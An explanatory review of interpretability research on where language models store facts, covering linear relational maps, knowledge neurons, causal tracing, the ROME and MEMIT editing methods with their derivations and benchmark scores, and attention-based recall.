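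The maps can also be used to recover facts that a model's answer doesn't show. When a prompt stated twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then began the sentence a third time, GPT-J completed it with "Oslo". Over 11,891 prompts of this kind, GPT-J ranked the true answer first 2% of the time. Applying the map for the relation to the last mention of the subject gave the true answer 54% of the time.

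### What the linear maps share

If each relation had its own unrelated map, a model would share structure between subjects but not between relations. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested whether the maps are unrelated by applying each one to the subjects of all the other relations. The maps for the gender that people associate with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were almost interchangeable, at about 65% accuracy. The occupation map even did better on characteristics than the characteristic map did. The maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a dish also belonged to a group whose maps worked on one another's subjects. Christ and colleagues concluded that the maps extract broad properties, such as country or gender, from any subject, rather than representing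 distinct relations.

The same researchers compressed the maps. One matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 rows and columns, so 47 of them contain about 788 million numbers. A shared structure with fewer than a million numbers could generate all 47 and gave more right answers than separate matrices estimated from eight examples each. The comparison favors the compressed version because the researchers trained it directly on the right answers. It got 42% right on facts outside its training data in a larger set of 79 relations, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer.

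When whole relations were left out of training, the shared structure could produce working maps only for those close to relations it already had. In arithmetic, however, after training on some operations such as "plus 6" or "times 9", it produced maps for others with an average accuracy of 96%. Numbers follow strict rules, as family relations do, but most other relations are less orderly.

A more recent study questions whether linearity is a property of the relation at all. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that a linear map reproduced the answers of the model OLMo-3-7B for 87.5% of capital cities but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then tried to predict such differences without using the relations. For each subject, they measured which words the model was likely to produce after a neutral prompt, such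 as "France is known for". Across 28 relations, the rank of the model's eventual answer among those words correlated at 0.74 with how well a linear map worked.

Their explanation is that a map works well when the subject's vector already makes the answer prominent. Relations with very few possible answers are an exception. For example, people are not mainly known for the gender of their names, but a map that has to choose between two answers can still do well.

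Given this finding, the linear maps are good evidence that a model uses a shared method to read out facts of the same relation, but weaker evidence that it stores those facts in shared weights. In the family-tree network, shared rules worked out the answer from properties such as generation and nationality. In a language model, a shared map may only read out "Paris" from a vector to which earlier layers have already added it, and the weights that added it could be specific to France.

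### Separate facts that form a map

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found that networks can impose a structure even on facts that follow no rule. Such facts are a hard case for the shared-structure view because they would seem to need a lookup table, with a separate entry for each pair. Capital cities are one example, since knowing the capital of France doesn't help anyone guess the capital of Peru.

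Their experiments resemble learning a metro network from a list of neighbouring stations. Someone could simply memorise the list. They could also draw a map, which would show that two distant stations are on the same line although no item on the list says so. The two kinds of memory correspond to two ways of calculating how strongly station u should suggest station v:

Lookup table: score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ · W · Φ(v)

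Map: score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Φ(u) is the vector for station u. In the lookup table, the vectors are arbitrary labels, and the matrix W holds all the information about which stations are neighbours. In the map, the vectors themselves hold this information, because training has placed the vectors of connected stations near each other.

The researchers used networks of up to 50,000 stations, in which many lines run out from one central station and never meet again. They trained transformers on all the pairs of neighbouring stations. For three-quarters of the lines, they also trained the models to name the first stop after the centre when given the last stop. The models then did the same for the remaining lines with up to 100% accuracy. A model with only a lookup table would have to work back from the last stop one station at a time, for as many as ten stops. Learning to do this should be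 nearly impossible, because training never rewarded the intermediate steps and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the line.

The vectors for the first and last stops of a line were closer to each other than to the vectors for stops on other lines, which explains how a model could answer with a single comparison. The vectors had this arrangement even in models trained only on pairs of neighbouring stops. When the researchers fixed the vectors at random values, so that training couldn't arrange them, the models failed at the task.

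Noroozizadeh and colleagues couldn't fully explain why training produces a map instead of a lookup table. The models were large enough to store a table, and in a very small example, training took two steps to form a table and about 100 to form a map. For networks like these, a map also isn't much more compact, since a table is at most twice as complex. In a simplified model that can't form a table, they traced the map to a tendency of training to keep the broadest patterns of connection and filter out the finer ones. They suspect that transformers have the same tendency but mix it with some lookup.

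The result answers the objection that networks share structure only when the data have an obvious rule, but it doesn't settle the case of capital cities. Noroozizadeh and colleagues accept that a lookup table is enough to explain how transformers store unrelated facts, and they see a need for the map only where facts interlock. Their experiments also used artificial networks of symbols, while tests of similar reasoning in ordinary language have had mixed results. Where models do store facts as a map, this has drawbacks as well as benefits. A map is less exact than a table and may suggest connections that don't exist. Changing one fact may also disturb its neighbours, so the researchers expect a map to make editing harder.

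### Concepts that have no word

Hinton could name the concept "generation", which his network learned without a word for it. A network could also learn a useful concept that nobody has named, as Kelly expects of models trained on cell images. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from the trained system and chose positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied the positions and got better at solving others of the same kind. They learned from examples, so the concepts needed no names. However, four is a small group, and improvement on selected positions doesn't show that a player has acquired exactly the concept AlphaZero uses.

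Another approach is to invent the missing words. In 2025 the computer scientists John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim, who had also worked on the chess study, argued that existing vocabulary is inadequate for understanding AI systems. They proposed adding a new word to a model's vocabulary and training it to stand for a chosen concept, so that people could use the word in prompts. Their first examples controlled the length and variety of a model's answers. Both already have ordinary names, so the examples show that a model can learn a coined word, but not yet that such a word can give people a concept they lacked.

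A model may also have representations that it can't easily put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the representations it can verbalize. Their method uses the same kind of Jacobian as Hernandez and colleagues, but averages it over many varied prompts instead of prompts about a single relation. It translates an activation into the words the model is ready to produce at that point. In Anthropic's model Claude, these verbalizable representations make up a small part of the activity. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe them as occupying a band of intermediate layers.

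One finding supports the shared-structure view. Once the representation of France was active in the part of Claude's activity that it can readily report, the model could use it to give the country's capital, currency or continent, so a single representation served several relations. When the researchers prevented Claude from using this part, it could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but it lost more complex abilities. Much of the model's knowledge therefore seems to depend on representations outside this part. The method can't identify them because it expresses everything in the model's existing vocabulary, so a concept without a word can appear only as a mixture of words for other things.

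### Whether a researcher's label fits

In all these studies, someone has to decide what a unit or a map represents. "Generation" is Hinton's word for the pattern he saw in a set of weights, and another description might fit the same weights. Hinton and colleagues noted that people more easily think they understand a network when all its units have names, but that this understanding can be an illusion if many units together produce the network's behavior.

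Hinton replied that the claim doesn't need the label. A researcher can list the people for whom a unit is active instead of saying that the unit means "old". Each unit then divides the people into two groups, apart from some borderline cases, and a good set of units divides them in ways that make the regularities easy to state. The claim then doesn't depend on whether the network understands what "old" means.

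This works for 24 people because the list is complete. No one can list every input to a language model, so a label for one of its units or maps is also a prediction about untested inputs, and it can be wrong. Christ and colleagues found that their map for the first letter of a word also worked for the superlatives of adjectives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective, as "smallest" may begin with "small". A map that copies the beginning of a word would explain both results, but neither label describes copying. In the study by Rohweder and colleagues, the map for where people studied did unexpectedly well, but for 54 of the 91 people, the first token of the model's answer was just "University", which the map could predict without any information about the person.

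For language models, a stronger reply is to change the representation and check whether the answer changes as the label predicts. Hernandez and colleagues did this when they edited a model's representation of Miles Davis so that the model said he played the guitar. The test shows that the representation affects that answer, but it doesn't rule out effects on others. The interchangeable gender maps suggest that one representation often serves several relations. Someone who trusted the label "gender of an occupation" and edited the representation that the map uses could also change which gender the model associates with degrees and characteristics.

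## The view that a fact has an address in the weights

A linear map can read "Paris" from the vector at "Tower" once a language model's earlier layers have added it there. In the address view, those layers look up "Paris" using the subject of the fact as the address. Researchers developed this view between 2020 and 2023 on models that are now old and small, but current editing methods still build on it. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, describe locating a fact and then editing it as the dominant approach to changing facts in a model.

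### The MLP layer as a key-value memory

The MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that the two matrices of such a layer work as a lookup. Each unit in the middle of the layer has a list of incoming weights in the first matrix, which they called its key, and a list of outgoing weights in the second, its value. The layer compares the input vector x with every key and adds up the values in proportion to the match:

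MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of unit i, and f turns negative numbers into zero, so a unit whose key doesn't match contributes nothing. An MLP layer returns a blend of every value whose key matches to some degree, whereas a database returns only the record with the requested key.

To find out what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues randomly picked 160 units from a 16-layer model with 4,096 units in each MLP layer. For each unit, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every unit and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns were in the wording. For example, one unit responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in meaning were more common in the upper layers, where one unit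 responded to text about television shows.

The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each one into a ranking of words, using the matrix the model uses to make its final prediction. They then checked whether the top word was the next word in the text that most activated the corresponding key. It almost never was in the lower ten layers. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Some values did much better, such as one in the fifteenth layer whose top word, "each", was correct for 68% of the 50 inputs that most activated its key.

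These results are better evidence that the layers work as a memory than that each fact has its own entry. The patterns were phrases and topics, and a typical input activated hundreds of units in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single value. A fact stored in this way would usually be a blend of many entries.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the few units that matter most for a given fact. They used BERT, a model trained to fill in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". The version they tested has 12 layers with 3,072 MLP units each, or 36,864 in all. For each unit, they raised the activation in small steps from zero to its normal value w̄ and added up how steeply the probability P of the right answer rose along the way:

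score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(α · w̄)/∂w dα

Here w is the unit's activation and α runs from 0 to 1. A high score means that much of the answer's probability depends on that unit. Some units score highly because they respond to the grammar or wording of the prompt. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with about nine wordings of each fact and kept only the units that scored highly for most of them.

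This left an average of 4.13 units per fact, which they called knowledge neurons. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these units on average, while two facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting a fact's units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The two units for Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences stating that Dublin is the capital, and weakly to sentences that only mentioned both places.

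The number of units is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average lay between two and five. Switching those units off still left the right answer with about 71% of its probability, so the rest of the network must also support the fact. Editing the units also worked poorly in a later test. When Meng and colleagues used this method to insert false facts into GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 28.7% of cases, compared with 22.2% before any edit. This may understate what the method can do, because they ran it with default settings on a different kind of model from BERT. Researchers still look for such units, and *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process images.

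### From single units to a whole matrix

A different reading of the same layer proved more useful for editing. As *KnowledgeDebugger* explains, the key can instead be the whole list of activations in the middle of the layer. The second matrix, W, turns this list k into the output v:

v = W · k

On this reading the number of possible keys is unlimited, and each weight in W takes part in many key-value pairs. James Anderson and Teuvo Kohonen described such memories in 1972. In the simplest version, W is a sum of one small table for each stored pair:

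W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

If the keys have length one and are at right angles to one another, multiplying W by k₁ returns exactly v₁. If k₁ overlaps with k₂, the result also contains some of v₂.

Bau, Liu and colleagues first used this idea to edit a modern network, an image generator, in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020). The generator had learned to draw churches, often with domes, and they wanted it to draw trees in place of the domes. Retraining it on altered pictures would have required someone to alter all those pictures by hand, as *CreativeGAN* (2021) points out. Bau and colleagues instead treated one layer as a memory. The key was the vector the layer received at the places where a dome would appear, and the new value was the vector that produces a tree. They changed the layer's weights so that this key led to this value, while changing the outputs for other keys as little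 as possible.

*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) adapted the method to image classifiers, and *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) still uses it for them. These edits change a rule that should apply to every church, for example, whereas an edit to a language model has to change what the model has stored about one tower without changing what it has stored about others.

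### Causal tracing, step by step

To edit a fact in this way, someone has to choose a layer and a position in the sentence. Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing for this purpose. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
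3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved vector, at one layer and one position. The rest of the computation continues from there.

The effect of the restored vector is the difference between the last two runs:

effect = P(Seattle, restored) − P(Seattle, corrupted)

Meng and colleagues traced each of their 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL ten times, with a different sample of noise each time. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token, in layer 15 of 48, raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss.

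That vector contains everything the earlier layers have added, so the researchers next tested the MLP layers and attention separately. At the subject's last token, restoring only what the MLP layers added brought back up to 6.6 points, and restoring only what attention added brought back 1.6. For this comparison they restored ten neighboring layers at once, because restoring a single MLP layer's output had almost no effect. They concluded that the information builds up over many layers, which makes it harder to argue that a fact is stored in just one.

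A further test gives better evidence that the MLP layers do the lookup. Meng and colleagues again restored one vector at a time, but kept the MLP layers at that position fixed at their corrupted outputs. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, although restoring one in the higher layers still did. A clean version of the name therefore helps little until the middle MLP layers have processed it. They saw no such change when they fixed attention in the same way.

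This pattern holds on average, but some facts don't follow it. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the important token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. The strongest layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. When *KnowledgeDebugger* traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three different prompts, the strongest layers were 16, 12 and 20.

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well, since each adds its output to the same running vector. They did not claim that each fact has its own layer. On this view, a fact's address is the key that the model computes for the subject, and the layer is largely a matter of choice. Tracing was meant to guide that choice, but Hase and colleagues found that it hardly predicts where an edit works best.

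### Deriving the rank-one edit

Meng and colleagues then adapted Bau's method to language models as ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes only W, the second matrix of one MLP layer in the middle of the model. To make the model give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, for example, the method needs a key k, a new value v* and a matrix C that describes the layer's other keys.

The key k is the list of activations that W receives at the last token of "Eiffel Tower". These activations vary with the words before the name, so the researchers average them over about 20 short texts that begin differently and end in the name. Without the varied beginnings, the overall score of the edits fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

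The value v* is a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" if the layer outputs it at that position. Gradient descent finds it by adjusting the layer's output vector while the weights stay fixed. The search also penalizes any change in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower.

The matrix C equals KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use, and it records which directions those keys tend to point in. Nobody has a list of the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 activation vectors collected while the model processed Wikipedia text.

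The derivation starts from an assumption, that training has left W as the best possible fit to the stored pairs. This means that W makes the sum of squared differences between Wkᵢ and vᵢ as small as it can be. Setting the derivative of that sum to zero gives

W C = V Kᵀ

where the columns of V are the stored values. The edited matrix Ŵ should also fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it must satisfy Ŵk = v* exactly. The standard method for finding a minimum under such a condition adds one term containing an unknown vector Λ:

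Ŵ C = V Kᵀ + Λ kᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W) C = Λ kᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C then gives

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk = v* determines Λ. Inserting the last equation into it gives v* = Wk + Λ (kᵀC⁻¹k), so Λ is (v* − Wk) divided by the number kᵀC⁻¹k. The complete edit is

new W = W + (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first bracket is the correction, the difference between what the layer should output for the Eiffel Tower and what it outputs now. The second determines how much of the correction other keys receive, and the division ensures that k itself receives all of it. Mathematicians call such a change "rank one" because every row is a multiple of the same row. It usually alters every number in the matrix a little, so the address in this view is a direction that keys can point in, not a small group of weights. On GPT-2 XL the procedure takes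 about two seconds.

The algebra guarantees Ŵk = v* for any matrix, even one filled with random numbers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear step can be treated as a memory of this kind, and applies ROME to several matrices of Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. Getting the model to output "Rome" after one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the matrix held "Paris" before. Better evidence would be an edit that carries over to new wordings, doesn't affect facts about other landmarks, and works less well when made elsewhere in the network. Meng and colleagues tried the edit at every combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL, and it carried over best at the subject's last token in the middle layers.

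### Why one edit both generalises and does damage

The formula also gives the effect on every other key. If q is another key, its output changes by

(kᵀC⁻¹q / kᵀC⁻¹k) · (v* − Wk)

so q receives a share of the same correction, and the share depends on how much q overlaps with k.

A two-dimensional example shows how the edit works. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W returns every key unchanged. The edit should make the key k = (1, 0) return v* = (0, 1). Before the edit, Wk is (1, 0), so the correction is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Here kᵀC⁻¹k is 1. The change to W is the column (−1, 1) times the row (1, 0), which gives a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Adding it to the identity gives a new W with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

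| Key | Share of the correction | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | 100% | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0.96, 0.28) | 96% | (0.96, 0.28) | (0, 1.24) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 60% | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |
| (0, 1) | 0% | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Suppose the Eiffel Tower's key is (0.96, 0.28) when the name comes after different words. This key should receive the correction and gets nearly all of it, so the edit generalises. If the key for the Louvre, which should stay in Paris, is (0.6, 0.8), it also receives 60% of the correction, and this is damage. The formula distinguishes the two cases only by the amount of overlap. A method that applied no correction to overlapping keys would protect the Louvre, but the edit would then fail whenever the tower's name came after new words.

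The matrix C can reduce the damage by steering the change away from directions that many keys use. Suppose the stored keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and 99 copies of (0.6, 0.8). With C calculated from these keys, the same edit gives (0.6, 0.8) only about 1% of the correction instead of 60%. But the output for the rare key (0, 1), which the first edit didn't change, now moves from (0, 1) to about (0.74, 0.26). The formula keeps the total error small, so it protects common keys even when that means larger errors for rare ones. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which gives it more room to avoid such conflicts, but it also has far more keys.

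Applying the edit at "Tower" can also damage other facts about the Eiffel Tower. In a model that reads from left to right, the vector at "Tower" can't depend on the words that follow, so "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Eiffel Tower was designed by" produce the same key there. After the edit, the layer outputs the same new value for both. For the prompt about the designer, later layers must filter out the part about Rome. The penalty on changes to "Eiffel Tower is a" helps only as far as it also protects the tower's other properties.

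Dividing by kᵀC⁻¹k can also cause trouble, because a very small value makes the change to the matrix very large. *KnowledgeDebugger* shows this with a single edit that moves China to Antarctica. The subject, "China", is one token at the very start of the prompt. The size of the change was about a thousand times outside its normal range, and the model became 50 times worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity. An edit that made Paris the capital of Germany, with the subject in the middle of the prompt, caused no such collapse.

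### Spreading thousands of edits over several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and its edits begin to interfere with one another after a few dozen. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts together. MEMIT differs from ROME in how strictly it enforces each new fact and in how many layers it changes.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the two methods as versions of the same problem. ROME makes the new fact a condition that the matrix must satisfy exactly. MEMIT adds the new facts to the list of pairs that the matrix should fit, and keeps the total squared error over old and new pairs as small as possible. The solution is

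new W = W + R K₁ᵀ (C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here the columns of K₁ are the keys of all the new facts, and the columns of R are the corrections they need. In the two-dimensional memory, MEMIT would apply only half of the correction. The key (1, 0) would return (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old value and the new one, and the key (0.6, 0.8) would return (0.3, 1.1) instead of (0, 1.4). This weakens the edit but also reduces the damage to the second key's output. In practice, a setting controls how much weight the old keys get in C.

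MEMIT also spreads each edit across MLP layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, the range that causal tracing had pointed to. For each fact, it first uses gradient descent to find the vector that the running total at the subject's last token should have after layer 8. It then edits the six layers in order. Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap between the current vector and the target, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. If each edit closes its intended share of the gap, all six layers contribute equally. Changing one layer alters the input to the next, so MEMIT reruns the model after each step to compute new keys.

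This procedure no longer requires a fact to be in one place. The address is still the subject's key, but each layer has its own version of that key and stores a sixth of the answer. Later methods keep most of this design. AlphaEdit, for example, adds a step meant to stop each edit from changing the matrix's output for knowledge that should stay the same.

### The scores as first published

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they created for the purpose. Each record specifies one change, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to another city, and comes with three tests that have become standard. The success score is the percentage of edits after which the new answer is more likely than the old one on the prompt used for the edit. The paraphrase score applies the same test to rewordings of that prompt. The locality score is the percentage of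 prompts about related subjects that share the old answer, such as the Louvre, for which the correct answer is still more likely than the new one.

| Model | Method | Facts edited | Success | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None | 0 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Training one layer on the new fact | 1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | The same, with a limit on each weight's change | 1 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
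| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 1 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 1 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME, one edit after another | 10,000 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 10,000 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | MEMIT | 10,000 | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

Ordinary training on the new fact either changed neighboring facts too or failed to carry over to new wordings, depending on how tightly the researchers limited it. ROME largely avoided both problems, losing less than three points of locality on GPT-2 XL. With 10,000 edits in one model, ROME's scores fell to chance level, while MEMIT's stayed high, although it lost about ten points of locality compared with the unedited GPT-J. For small numbers of edits, ROME's changes carried over to rewordings better than MEMIT's, probably because ROME enforces each new fact exactly.

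After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Some edits changed more than they should have. After an edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Fifteen volunteers compared texts about 50 edited facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as consistent with the new fact than text from the limited form of training, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

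The tests are lenient. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model that gives Rome 2% and Paris 1% would pass. ROME's edits did much better than this, with the new answer leading by an average of 98 percentage points on the edited prompt and 63 on rewordings. Both methods store a fact in one direction only. Editing "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" doesn't change the model's answer to "Who runs Apple?", because that prompt has a different subject and therefore a different key.

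The locality score also misses the damage that comes from sharing a key, because it only covers prompts about other subjects, not other questions about the edited one. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, tested this with MEMIT on three more recent models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models ranked the newly inserted answer above the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases when the question was about a different property of the edited subject, compared with only 18% to 21% when it was about the same property of a different subject. In the Eiffel Tower example, this is closer to making the model answer "Rome" whenever the tower comes up than to changing the tower's location.

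The model may also process an edited fact differently from the original. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger*, the unedited GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and the first sign of that answer appeared among the likeliest words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer, "Germany", was the top word by layer 24. This is only one example, but it suggests that the edit added a strong new signal and did not simply replace an existing entry.

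### The same recipe with spoken questions

Some recent models take speech as well as text. An audio encoder, itself a transformer, turns the recording into vectors, which a language model then processes. Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, applied causal tracing and editing to one such model, Qwen2-Audio. They used a text-to-speech system to read out prompts from CounterFact and a second collection of facts. Speech has no tokens to mark where the subject is, so they located it with a program that matches words to times in the recording, and added noise to that part. They then restored clean activations in nine neighboring layers at a time.

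For the CounterFact prompts, the middle and late layers of the audio encoder, around layers 25 to 31, had the largest effects. The first word of the subject mattered most in those layers, whereas in GPT-2 XL the last token of the subject did. Among the language model's MLP layers, the middle ones again had the largest effect.

Chung and colleagues then edited 500 facts with a rank-one change, restoring the original weights after each. They scored the edits with the three standard tests:

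| What they changed | Success | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.4 | 24.4 | 76.2 |
| One layer of the audio encoder | 78.2 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
| One layer of the language model | 79.7 | 56.3 | 60.6 |
| One layer of each | 95.2 | 78.7 | 64.7 |
| Both parts, by ordinary training | 98.4 | 73.1 | 49.6 |

The method works here, but less well than in the original tests. Even the best version, which edits both parts, lost more than 11 points of locality, four times as much as ROME lost in GPT-2 XL. In the language model alone, ordinary training scored 97.6 for success and 70.0 for paraphrase, both higher than the rank-one edit, but its locality was worse.

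Chung and colleagues conclude that the audio encoder and the language model store facts jointly, but the tracing results have another possible explanation. The noise damages the sound of the name, and the encoder identifies the spoken words. Restoring the encoder's late layers may therefore just give the language model a clean name to look up. An edit in the encoder could likewise work by changing which subject the language model receives, without changing the stored fact. Typing the question after such an edit would help distinguish these explanations, because typed text doesn't pass through the encoder.

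## The view that a fact is spread over many parts of the network

In the spread-out view, many weights contribute to each answer, and each of those weights also contributes to many other answers, so no single place in the network holds a fact. This view partly overlaps with the address view. ROME, which rewrites one fact in one MLP layer, changes nearly every number in a large matrix, so its inventors also treat a fact as spread out within that matrix. The two views disagree about whether a fact is also spread over many layers, and over attention as well as MLP layers.

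### Memory without addresses

An ordinary computer memory stores each item at a numbered address, which a program needs to retrieve it. Hinton and colleagues pointed out in 1986 that people can instead recall things from a description. Many people can quickly name someone who fits "an actor, intelligent, a politician", and they can often do this even when part of a description is wrong. A computer would usually have to search all its records for the best match.

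In a distributed network, a description of an item turns on some of the units, and the connections between units then fill in the rest of the pattern. Training stores a new item by adjusting the connections so that the item's pattern becomes stable, meaning that the units tend to stay in it once they reach it. Each connection helps to store many patterns, so Hinton and colleagues concluded that nobody can point to where the network stores a particular item.

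They applied this conclusion only within a module, because they expected the whole network to have specialised parts. In their simplest design for "chimpanzees like onions", one group of units always represents whoever does the liking and another always represents what they like, but either group can take on the pattern for chimpanzees or any other animal or food. Finding that facts depend mainly on certain layers would therefore fit the 1986 argument, but finding a fact that depends on a few weights no other fact uses would contradict it.

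Transformers compute each token in a single pass through the layers rather than settling into a stable pattern, so the 1986 argument about shared weights may not hold for them. Researchers have tested whether it does by following the computation through that pass.

### Recall in three steps

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and a similar number for GPT-J. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". They concluded that recall usually takes three steps:

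1. Early MLP layers add many facts about the subject to the vector at its last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers uses the relation to extract the right answer from the subject's vector.

The researchers inferred the order of the last two steps by blocking attention, the only mechanism that can move information between positions. They prevented the last position from attending to certain earlier words, in nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect was largest in earlier layers.

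To study the first step, they turned the subject's vector into a ranking of words and measured what share of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Cancelling the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%.

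For the third step, they examined what each layer added at the last position. In 68.2% of the prompts for GPT-2 XL, the top word in at least one attention layer's output was the model's final answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before attention extracted it, so attention was selecting it from many candidates and not just copying the top word.

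So far this mostly agrees with the proposal by Meng and colleagues that MLP layers look up a fact and attention copies it to the end. The difference is in the weights of attention itself. An attention layer consists of several heads, which work in parallel, each with its own weights. Geva and colleagues calculated which words each head would favor if it attended to a given token:

G = Eᵀ · W · E

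Here E holds the vectors for all the tokens in the vocabulary, and W is the matrix a head applies to whatever it attends to. A large number in G means attending to one token makes another more likely as the next word. When attention extracted the answer, some head had that answer among its top ten words for one of the subject's tokens in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 XL these links were spread over 150 heads, and the most frequently involved heads encoded hundreds of them.

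Some facts therefore seem to be partly stored in attention weights, which ROME doesn't change. The calculation is approximate because it uses the tokens' starting vectors, while a head in a running model receives vectors that earlier layers have changed. It also showed no such link in most cases.

### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, examined the extraction step more closely, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. Their method relies on the fact that the final vector is a sum of what every layer has added. Apart from a rescaling, the model computes a word's score by multiplying this vector by an output vector u for the word, so the score is also a sum:

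score = u · h₀ + Σ u · aᵢ + Σ u · mᵢ

Here h₀ is the starting vector at the last position, and aᵢ and mᵢ are what attention and the MLP in layer i add there. Each term shows how much one component raises or lowers the word's score. The researchers split the attention terms further, by head and by the words each head attended to. For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four sources of support for "Italy":

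| Component | Main source of its information | Words it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Italy, Rome |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Italy, Spain and other countries |
| Mixed heads | Both | Italy above all, and other countries |
| MLP layers at the last position | Probably the relation | Many countries, including Italy |

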